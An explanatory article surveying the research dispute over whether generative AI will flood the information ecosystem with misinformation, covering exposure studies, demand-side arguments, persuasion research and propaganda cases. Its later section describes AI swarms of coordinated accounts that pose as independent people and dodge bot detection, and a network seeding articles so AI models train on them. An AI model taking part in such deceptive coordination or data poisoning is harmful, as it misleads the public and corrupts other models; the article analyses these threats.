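# Will generative AI flood the information ecosystem with misinformation? The dispute among researchers

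## The predicted flood, and how much misinformation people saw before generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The term became common after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within about a year, journalists, business leaders and some prominent AI researchers were predicting that generative AI would fill the internet with convincing misinformation. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. When they do, it is usually called disinformation.

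Misinformation researchers disagree about whether to expect this. In an early dissent, *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) called the fears "overblown", chiefly because they think demand for falsehood limits its spread more than supply does. Felix Simon, a communication researcher, was then at the University of Oxford, and Sacha Altay, an experimental psychologist, was at the University of Zurich. Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. Other researchers expect coordinated AI accounts and persuasive chatbots to do real damage.

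Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people talking about different stages of one process. For a falsehood to change anything, someone has to make it, other people have to see it, some of them have to believe it, and some of the believers have to act differently. An increase at one stage doesn't necessarily lead to an increase at the next. Before the 2016 US election, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that these posts made up only 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, and that later research found no link between exposure to the Russian campaign and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour.

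People's beliefs can also change without much change in their behavior. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite numerous studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected people's beliefs but barely changed their voting intentions. And a falsehood can do harm without convincing anybody. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, give the example of a Republican who recognizes a Democrat's claim as false and thinks worse of Democrats for it.

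### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

Simon, Altay and Mercier begin their essay by quoting three warnings from the 2023 press: that generative AI would "trigger the next misinformation nightmare", that people "will not be able to know what is true anymore", and that the world was facing a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

Warnings like these combine four worries, which the three researchers separate. The first is about quantity. If falsehoods cost almost nothing to make, ill-intentioned people can "flood the zone" and drown out factual content. The second is about quality, since AI might make misinformation more plausible and harder to debunk. The third is personalization, with each falsehood fitted to the tastes of the person who receives it. The fourth is that chatbots make things up, and honest users may pass the errors on. Only the worry about quantity is strictly a prediction of a flood. Quality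 and personalization mainly affect whether people believe a falsehood, and someone could accept that AI will multiply falsehoods while doubting that it will make them more convincing, or the other way round.

For *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,490 experts from business, government, academia and civil society between September 4 and October 9, 2023. They ranked misinformation and disinformation, whether or not AI-generated, as the most severe of 34 global risks over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. When asked to pick up to five risks likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2024, 53 percent picked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second only to extreme weather at 66 percent. Close to three billion people were due to vote over the next two years, and the Forum warned that falsehoods might undermine the legitimacy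 of newly elected governments and lead to unrest, from violent protests to terrorism.

The same respondents were not very worried about AI in general in the short run. In a companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), the Forum noted that "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. Their short-term fear was specifically of falsehood magnified by AI. *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports that in January 2026 misinformation and disinformation still ranked second over two years, behind geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons).

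AI researchers were worried as well. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened), ranked highest, with 86 percent answering "substantial" or "extreme". The figure was 79 percent for the scenario that came next, large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73 percent for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

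The survey's wording may explain why deepfakes oddly ranked above engineered viruses. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two in their results. Perhaps respondents thought false information was the most likely scenario on the list. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took the survey. A more important limitation is that their expertise is in what machines will be able to make, which gives them no particular advantage in judging whether people will look at it or believe it.

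The general public shared the worry. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries, including Brazil, Japan, the UK and the US, in which 84 percent of respondents worried that people would use AI to make fake content. All these figures measure what people feared in the first year or two of ChatGPT, not how much misinformation there was. The 2024 elections were the first large test of those fears.

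### How much people saw before

Forecasts of a flood predict an increase in misinformation, so they need a baseline. Researchers had one because the 2016 US election had prompted a large effort to measure "fake news". They tried to measure exposure, meaning the misinformation people actually see rather than all that exists.

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) took the widest view, in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*. They combined Nielsen's television ratings panel of about 100,000 people with panels that tracked desktop and mobile use, covering January 2016 to December 2018. Americans spent an average of 460 minutes a day on media. News took up at most 14.2 percent of that time, with 54 minutes a day on television and 9.7 online. Fake news took up 0.15 percent of the total, or roughly 40 seconds a day. They counted as fake news any time spent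 on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had listed as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan, plus an estimate for headlines that people scrolled past without clicking. The list was broad enough to include Breitbart, a large partisan site that publishes many true stories.

An average of 40 seconds could mean that everybody sees a little misinformation or that a few people see a great deal. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found that a few people saw most of it. They matched voter registration records to 16,442 active Twitter accounts and sampled the tweets that each person's feed would have contained between August 1 and December 6, 2016. Of the political links in those feeds, 5.0 percent led to fake news sources. One percent of the people had 80 percent of the exposures to these sources,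 and 0.1 percent, or about sixteen accounts, did nearly 80 percent of the sharing. The typical heavy sharer of fake news tweeted 71 times a day, while the typical panel member tweeted once in ten days. Grinberg and colleagues think many of the heavy sharers were "cyborgs", people who were using software to do part of their posting well before ChatGPT.

Panel members other than the heaviest users had far fewer links to fake sources in their feeds, an average of 204 in the last month of the campaign. People don't read everything in a feed, so the researchers assumed, based on earlier work, that they see about 5 percent of it, or about ten of those links in the month. This is an estimate because nobody observed what the panel members looked at.

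Percentages in this literature vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the choice of denominator.

| Unreliable sites as a share of | Where and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All media time, television included | US, 2016–2018 | 0.15% | Allen and colleagues |
| All news consumption | US, 2016–2018 | about 1% | Allen and colleagues |
| Political links in Twitter feeds | US voters, August–December 2016 | 5.0% | Grinberg and colleagues |
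| Visits to news sites | US, around the 2016 election | 5.9% | Budak and colleagues |
| Web traffic | US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% | Budak and colleagues |

All of these figures are far from what people imagine. Americans guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to Budak and colleagues' review of the field in *Nature*. Budak and colleagues also complain that commentators confuse what people share with what they see, because sharing is public and easy to count. The review itself makes this mistake when it gives 6.7 percent as the fraction of political links seen on Twitter that came from untrustworthy sources. In the original paper, that figure is for links shared.

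Their main conclusion is that average exposure is low and concentrated among a narrow fringe who want the material. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62 percent of the visits to untrustworthy sites during the 2016 campaign. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3 percent of users accounted for about 80 percent of the exposure to extremist channels. These viewers were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and many arrived through subscriptions or links from fringe sites. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. When the far-right network Parler lost its hosting after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall.

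This is good evidence that the heaviest consumers seek out such content. But the review relies on studies of both extremist and false videos, which are not the same thing. It is also not a wholly independent check on the 0.15 percent, since David Rothschild and Duncan Watts worked on both papers.

### What falls outside the counts

Nearly all of these studies use lists of unreliable websites, and count everything published by a listed site as fake and nothing published elsewhere. This method wrongly includes accurate stories from unreliable sites and misses the false stories that reliable sites sometimes publish. Grinberg and colleagues also included only political tweets that linked to a page outside Twitter, so they did not count rumours typed out without a link or doctored photographs posted directly. Leaving out such photographs limits what the study can add to a dispute about generative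 AI, which can make pictures and videos.

Tay and colleagues make this criticism most forcefully. They argue that obvious fake news is the small and easily counted part of the problem. People can also mislead with true facts, by selecting them, slanting them or removing their context, and they often do so in outlets that no researcher would list as dubious. The gist of a story may also spread from a fringe site to mainstream coverage, where it reaches people who never visited the original source. They attribute much of the false belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism to high-profile media coverage of fraudulent research. They are a little unfair to Grinberg and colleagues when they write that the Twitter study looked only at sites known for fabricated stories, because it also included sites that were merely careless in their editing. The criticism still holds, though,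 because the study's method would not count a misleading story in a respected newspaper as misinformation.

The two camps agree more about politicians and television than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues hold that mainstream media are a key route for false claims to reach broad audiences, and that such claims often start with political elites. Allen and colleagues treated no television station as fake news, so the 0.15 percent figure does not include any television viewing. They suspect that ordinary news, or the avoidance of news, misinforms the public more than fake news does. False claims on television can also change what people do. Tay and colleagues cite a study that used the more or less random position of cable channels in different American localities, and found that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

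So the famous percentage is a decent estimate of the audience for disreputable websites, but not of the share of falsehood in what Americans take in. The estimate is still useful here because generative AI makes anonymous sites full of invented news cheaper to produce, and before AI those sites published a lot but had few readers.

Researchers mostly cannot observe encrypted chats or offline conversations, and a low count of misinformation on Twitter doesn't show how much circulates in family group chats. Most of the figures are also getting old. They cover 2016 to 2021, and the data in the two most detailed studies end nearly four and nearly six years before ChatGPT's release.

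The largest gap in the evidence is geographical, since most of it comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect false and extremist content to make up more of what people see in countries with less reliable news outlets, less press freedom or less trust in the media. Platforms also do less about such content there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, and only 13 percent of that time went to countries other than the US. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, still found little research on how people in fragile states respond to hostile deepfakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their own argument rests mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They say they cannot rule out a larger negative effect in other countries, but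 that generative AI might also do more good there.

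## The case that demand, not supply, limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier think people saw little misinformation before generative AI because most did not want it, rather than because little was available. Much of *Misinformation reloaded?* follows from this view. They argue that more supply leads people to consume more misinformation only if supply was short to begin with or some demand had gone unmet.

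Researchers who hold this view argue that misinformation was already abundant and free before generative AI, while good journalism was often behind a paywall, and that many false posts went unnoticed. Generative AI reduces the work of producing falsehoods, but readers never had to do that work. People who want misinformation also don't need a particular story. Someone looking for confirmation that vaccines are dangerous can use almost any story that supports the idea, and people invented such stories long before they had software to help.

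Some evidence about consumers also suggests that demand limits misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025) note that people with unfavorable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-skeptical websites. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, presumably because people there have more reason to suspect a conspiracy.

Attention is the other limit. AI can write more articles, but people don't have more time to read them, so each new falsehood competes with everything else they might look at, most of which is entertainment. Simon and Altay call attention "the main bottleneck", but they allow an exception for "data voids", topics with so little published about them that a few fabricated pages could have a stronger effect.

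The argument is weakest where it infers low demand from low consumption. People may also see little misinformation because journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals keep it away from them, and the 2023 essay credits these professionals with its rarity in wealthy democracies. If so, filtering partly explains the low consumption that the argument attributes to demand, and filtering that copes with today's supply might not cope with ten times as much, especially in countries where such professionals are scarce.

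### An analogy from music

AI-generated tracks have already flooded music streaming. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the streaming service Deezer (2026) reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1 to 3 percent of streams. That share overstates the human audience, because up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, people listening to AI music would account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

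So an enormous increase in supply can leave consumption nearly unchanged. But Deezer's figures don't show why. The company labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners may be ignoring them or may never come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar songs, and most new music by humans probably gets few streams too. A better test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded on the same day and recommended in the same way. The analogy also applies only to how much people consume, not to persuasion, because people don't have to believe a song to listen to it.

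### Quality, and a concession

The three researchers doubt that better fakes would succeed where more fakes fail, because deceivers could already make convincing fakes and mostly didn't. Photoshop has been around for decades, yet fact-checkers still spend much of their time on cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, such as a cropped photograph or an old video with a false caption. These are good enough for an audience that cares mainly about the story they support. Deceivers often don't even need a falsehood. Simon and Altay give the example of far-right politicians who use true stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general.

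Improving the quality of misinformation may also make it less effective, since a very sharp video can look too professional to be authentic and a more plausible lie may be duller. The source usually matters more than the quality. Simon and Altay argue that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a beautiful one shared by an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the user's video but can hardly make the user more trustworthy. This argument seems right for anonymous accounts, but it is less reassuring about impersonation, where someone uses a counterfeit news page or a cloned voice to exploit the reputation of a source that people already trust.

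In 2023 the researchers added that AI would help honest publishers too, and that they knew of no argument for a massive imbalance in favor of misinformation. Two years later Simon and Altay gave a reason to expect at least some imbalance. News organizations use AI cautiously because they lose their audience's trust when they make an embarrassing error, while people who fabricate for a living have little to lose if someone catches them. Newsrooms also have more money, so each saving is worth less to them. Simon and Altay therefore assume that cheaper, faster production of high-quality material will benefit deceivers proportionally more than reliable publishers. They don't think this has to make much difference to elections, since better production doesn't create demand.

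### How large would the imbalance have to be?

According to the 2023 essay, misinformation is so rare that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content for generative AI to shift the balance toward misinformation.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose misinformation is a share *p* of what people consume and reliable content is the rest, 1 − *p*. If reliable content becomes more appealing and people consume 1 percent more of it, the increase is 1 percent of 1 − *p*. To grow by the same amount, misinformation has to gain *g* percent, where *g* × *p* = 1 − *p*. So

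*g* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

Misinformation has to gain 19 percent to offset a 1 percent gain for reliable content when *p* is 5 percent, and 99 percent when *p* is 1 percent. The figures of 20 and 100 are these results rounded up.

The essay takes the figure from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), in which Acerbi, Altay and Mercier treat 1 to 5 percent as the realistic range for misinformation's share of the news people consume. They simulated 1,000 people who accept 60 percent of the reliable news they see and 30 percent of the misinformation, rates based on experiments in which participants judged true and fake headlines. With these rates, counting the items people accept instead of the items they consume doubles the required gains, to 38 and 198 percent.

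Acerbi and colleagues scored each simulated population by subtracting the misinformation it accepted from the reliable news it accepted. In their main result, ending all belief in misinformation improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60 to 61 percent. A hand calculation puts the equivalent increase at about 1.6 points. Of every 100 news items, people accept 57 reliable ones and 1.5 false ones, for a score of 55.5. Ending belief in misinformation adds 1.5 to the score, while each extra point of acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95. The discrepancy probably arises because the simulation varies acceptance from person to person. Nobody's rate can fall below zero, so setting the average to zero still leaves some people accepting a little misinformation. Either way, small changes in how people treat true news matter a great deal when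 misinformation is rare.

The 20-to-100 figure, however, depends heavily on the measure used. "Offsetting" here means keeping the same gap between the amounts of reliable and false content. If 95 reliable items grow by 1 percent and 5 false ones by 19 percent, the gap is still 90 items, but misinformation's share rises from 5 to 5.8 percent. The result is much less reassuring when measured by share, because misinformation's share rises whenever it grows faster than reliable content, by any margin. The advantage that Simon and Altay concede to deceivers in production would therefore be enough to raise misinformation's share of consumption if it carried through to what people consume.

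The calculation also weights every item equally, so a false report that a polling station has closed counts as much as an accurate football score. If misinformation's share is *p* and the average false item does *w* times as much harm as the average reliable item does good, the percentage gain for misinformation that cancels a 1 percent gain for reliable news falls to (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *w*). With *p* at 5 percent and *w* at 19, that gain is 1 percent.

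Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out extraordinarily damaging falsehoods, but they doubt that including them would change the result. They argue that every falsehood could have a true counterpart, and that believing the correction does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. That holds only if the correction reaches the same people in time. A voter who stays home because of a false report isn't helped by learning the truth the next morning. Most reliable news also isn't the counterpart of any falsehood. Their stronger reply is that much misinformation that looks very damaging seems to have had minimal effects when researchers measured them. Some misinformation is also trivial. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), whom Simon and Altay cite, analyzed 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading, and found that the AI-generated ones were more likely than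 the others to be about entertainment. Nobody has a good estimate of *w*, and it surely varies from one falsehood to another, so the 20-to-100 figure is a poor measure of how safe people are from misinformation, though it does show how rare misinformation was.

### Personalization and the cost of reaching people

Microtargeting means sending people different messages based on data about them. Generative AI can write a separate message for every voter, which no campaign could afford to do by hand. But the campaign still has to reach the right voter with each message, and Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that this was always the expensive part. AI doesn't make advertising space cheaper or get people to look at the ads.

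In 2023, skeptics could also point out that language models held no direct information about their users. But by 2025, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember users' preferences, and Staab and colleagues (2024) had found that models such as GPT-4 could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. Simon and Altay therefore rely more on evidence that tailoring messages to individuals adds little persuasive effect, even when it is technically possible. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but that microtargeted versions were not detectably more persuasive than generic ones. Some other studies report larger effects, often because they asked people how persuasive a message seemed. People give higher ratings to messages they already agree with, so these ratings are a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

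Political persuasion is hard. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

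This is strong evidence about advertising, where voters can't answer, but weaker evidence about conversation. A chatbot can respond to the objection a person raises, and an AI-run account that replies to strangers on social media doesn't have to buy an ad. The 2023 essay mentions in a footnote chatbots that might befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but sets the idea aside as "entirely speculative".

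Simon and Altay (2025) doubt that chatbots will do much to change people's politics, because there is little evidence that people change their politics much to match even a long-term partner's. The comparison is not very informative. People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to persuade them of, and few partners are working on behalf of a political campaign. Simon and Altay accept growing evidence that conversations with chatbots change opinions, but they point out that it comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to take part, and that reaching voters this way still costs more than ordinary campaigning.

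### Distrust and the value of a trusted source

AI could also do damage without anyone seeing a fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, and it requires only that people know convincing fakes exist. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd near Kamala Harris's plane were fabricated because the crowd didn't appear in the plane's reflection. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd, which thousands of people had seen in person.

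Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians were dismissing real recordings as fake before generative AI. By 2017, Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of him boasting about groping women. In their view, whether a denial works depends mainly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. In 2025 Simon and Altay called the risk "real" but thought AI added only a marginal advantage over ordinary lying. The Harris case fits that view, since thousands of witnesses made the denial easy to refute. But when a politician denies a private recording, there may be no witnesses to contradict the denial, and a plausible technical excuse then helps more.

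Distrust might also help good journalism. Simon and Altay suggest that as AI content spreads, people may value authentic content more and turn to sources they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this idea with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between February 25 and March 9, 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a small fraction of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 17,199 participants to one of two quizzes. One group tried to tell which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The other saw only real photographs and tried to name the countries where they were taken. Participants answered only 28 percent of the AI quiz's questions correctly, compared with 88 percent on the other quiz.

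The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and by 0.05 in the results that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Among the roughly 6,000 participants whose behavior the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. The extra visits faded within weeks, but after five months 1.1 percentage points more of these readers still subscribed, which cut cancellations by about a third. Their stated willingness to pay did not change.

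People can trust a newspaper slightly less and still use it more. Campante and colleagues explain this by supposing that readers care how a source compares with the alternatives. If AI makes every source less reliable but a good newspaper can check what it prints, its advantage over other sources grows even as trust in it falls.

The experiment is good evidence for that effect among people who already like the paper. About 94 percent of participants were subscribers, and participants rated their trust in the paper at about 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, with no detectable change among light ones. It is hard to infer from this how someone who distrusts all newspapers would respond. The participants also took a quiz from the newspaper itself about how hard fakes are to spot, which differs from being exposed to fakes for a year. A follow-up survey of a different sample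 in February 2026 found no effect on either concern or trust. The team has since run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), but the registration does not include results.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, a Canadian experiment, researchers showed 897 adults videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Participants became more likely to call news stories false, but no better at telling which ones were. By the logic of the model that Acerbi and colleagues, who are skeptics, use, if warnings about AI lowered acceptance of reliable news by just two percentage points, the harm would outweigh the benefit of ending all belief in misinformation. Perhaps the most serious danger in this model is that people stop believing true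 things, and fakes can contribute to that even if nobody believes them.

### Symptom or cause

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) make the broadest objection to the demand argument in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*. They dispute two claims that such arguments rely on, that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioral outcomes. They argue that misinformation is a nonnegligible part of what people see under any reasonably inclusive definition. They are probably right, given what the usual counts leave out, but a broader definition also makes generative AI less central because it includes things like true statistics quoted out of context, which people can produce without a language model.

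In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agree that nobody should ignore misinformation, and that it shapes the particular false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. They argue that deeper problems, such as polarization and mistrust, lead people both to accept the misinformation and to refuse the vaccine. On this account, if the autism claim disappeared, a person who distrusts doctors would find another reason to refuse.

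Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that mistrust makes people receptive to misinformation, which can then deepen their mistrust. In an earlier paper, Tay and colleagues had proposed a test: if misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing would change if all of it disappeared. They compare misinformation to a match, because people blame whoever struck the match for a fire even though the fire also needed oxygen.

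The test refutes the extreme view that misinformation never matters, which Altay and Mercier don't quite hold, but it doesn't show how much misinformation matters. To measure that, researchers need differences in exposure that are unrelated to people's prior attitudes, as in the study of American cable channels and social distancing. That study suggests that misleading news can change behavior even among people who didn't especially seek it out. Tay and colleagues make the stronger general argument.

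It is less clear how far this supports the prediction of a flood. The misleading news in that study came from television channels with large audiences, whereas generative AI mostly helps people without an audience yet. The feedback between mistrust and misinformation is a more serious problem for the demand argument. If misinformation increases mistrust and mistrust increases the appetite for misinformation, demand isn't a fixed limit, and extra supply could slowly raise it. Tay and colleagues point out that experiments lasting a few weeks would miss this. Acerbi and colleagues did model two kinds of feedback, in which accepted falsehoods either reduced acceptance of reliable news or increased the amount of misinformation in circulation. In the second version, misinformation overtook reliable news only when its feedback was about a hundred times as strong as that of reliable news. However,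 that simulation began with a population that encountered nineteen reliable stories for every false one.

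## The case for upheaval: the printing press, coordinated AI accounts and persuasive chatbots

Some historians and public figures compare generative AI to the printing press and expect an upheaval on a similar scale. They are not misinformation researchers, and their arguments concern change over centuries rather than effects on elections. The misinformation researchers who expect serious disruption make narrower claims about coordinated AI accounts and persuasive chatbots, which experiments can at least partly test.

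### The comparison with print

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the history of print to argue against the idea that more information brings people closer to the truth. Harari told the IMF (2024) that truth makes up only a small part of all information because it takes research and evidence to establish and is often painful. If he is right, cheaper copying will mostly spread untruths. His book *Nexus* (2024) gives the example of *The Hammer of Witches*, or *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual of 1486. Wink (2025) recounts in *Information has no essential link to truth* that the manual became an international bestseller and far outsold Copernicus's 1543 book on the heavenly spheres. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari argues that print flooded Europe with tales of a vast Satanic conspiracy, which fed the witch hunts of about 1500 to 1700.

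This example shows that print can spread dangerous nonsense, but not that supply determines what people believe. Printers could produce either book, and readers preferred the one about witches to a technical work of astronomy. Demand therefore explains much of the witch book's success, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect.

Harari also distinguishes AI from the printing press. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it, which AI can do.

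Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher worry mainly that people will depend on AI answers they can't check, which could happen without any flood of misinformation. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), they write that print caused a "profusion" of human thought, whereas AI achieves its "distillation and elaboration". Printed books let scholars replicate one another's findings step by step. A chatbot condenses an enormous amount of text into one fluent answer with no identifiable author, and they expect people to trust it too readily. They also mention that malicious actors are putting invented facts into the text that models learn from.

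Print changed what large numbers of people believed. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rich or literate cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to isolate the effect of the presses. The estimate depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz didn't affect religion in some other way.

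Print is an imperfect precedent for AI because it ended a scarcity of copies. A scribe could take six months to make one book, the historian Ada Palmer notes in *We are an information revolution species* (2023). When generative AI arrived, anyone with a phone could already publish to the world for almost nothing, so it lowered the cost of composing a text but not of copying or distributing one. Print could transform Europe partly because copies were scarce, and AI can't have the same effect for that reason. Harari's point about commentaries still partly holds, since a machine that composes text can also reply to its readers, which no earlier mass medium could do.

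People have also long been alarmed by new media. Psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes how the public and politicians worry about a new technology, such as radio or smartphones, and researchers start almost from scratch to study it. Before they have learned much, the worry shifts to a newer technology. Past panics are a reason to be wary of the next one, but they can't show that it is mistaken. If Rubin's estimate is right, so were the churchmen who feared that print would spread heresy. Orben's own complaint is that research starts over each time and comes too slowly to help.

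Palmer offers a third reading, that information revolutions have been the normal condition of human life for twenty generations. Printers in London had copies of Luther's Ninety-Five Theses seventeen days after their release in Wittenberg. The Inquisition and Shakespeare both worried about fake news, and in 1835 *The New York Sun* ran headlines about men on the Moon. Palmer argues that people learn to see through each new kind of fake, which is why the propaganda of the world wars now looks clumsy. That is reassuring in the long run, but the people who first saw that propaganda had to judge it without hindsight. Palmer also accepts that information revolutions do harm and that policy affects how much.

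### How AI accounts could fake a consensus

More specifically, misinformation researchers fear AI swarms, in which many AI-run accounts coordinate while posing as independent people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) has 22 contributors, including the established misinformation researchers Gordon Pennycook, David Rand, Sander van der Linden and Filippo Menczer. It defines a swarm as a set of accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to how people respond, can work across platforms and need little human supervision. Platforms caught older bot networks by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. A swarm would be harder to catch because each account could have its own style and posting hours.

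A swarm could make a fringe view look popular. Its accounts would settle into unrelated communities, introduce the same claim in each, worded the way its members talk, and like one another's posts. Real members would then see apparently unconnected people, perhaps from both political parties, arriving at the same opinion. People often adjust their views to what their peers seem to think, so some members would come to believe the claim and sincerely pass it on.

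The demand argument doesn't fully account for fake consensus. In that argument, a false post is one more item competing for attention, which uninterested people can ignore. But a fake consensus misleads people about what others think, which may change what they want to hear. It also undermines the sensible habit of taking agreement among many people as evidence. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a claim correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If one person secretly runs all 101 accounts, the majority is only as reliable as that person, and a deceiver can make it wrong every time.

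Repetition may add to the effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more likely to think a claim is true after seeing it repeatedly. Campaigns already exploit this by posting identical messages from many accounts. AI can reword the message each time, which makes the repetition harder to notice.

Most of these harms are still forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues call them "conditional claims" and expect them to depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content. The developments they report so far are more modest. Deepfakes appeared in several 2024 election campaigns, and fabricated news outlets now influence debates. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI models will learn from them. The paper's more dramatic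 forecasts include swarms that run millions of small experiments on their audiences, or that sow enough doubt about an electoral commission for people to accept a postponed election.

They also acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. On Twitter, only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts. They think AI can overcome the cost and speed limits of human operators. It may, but the Russian accounts also lacked an audience, and adding more accounts doesn't guarantee one. AI accounts that interact mostly with each other would mislead people only if they also tricked the recommendation algorithm into showing their posts to real users.

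### A propaganda site before and after AI

It is much clearer that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce. At the height of its 2016 operation, the Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, which detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell propaganda services.

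*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a Russian influence operation before and after it began using generative AI. The operation's site, DCWeekly.org, looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. Before September 20, 2023, it copied stories nearly word for word, largely from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the desired slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes along with the articles.

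The researchers analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, even when they used the site's busier months as the baseline and excluded a lull just before the switch. They then asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers substantially more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

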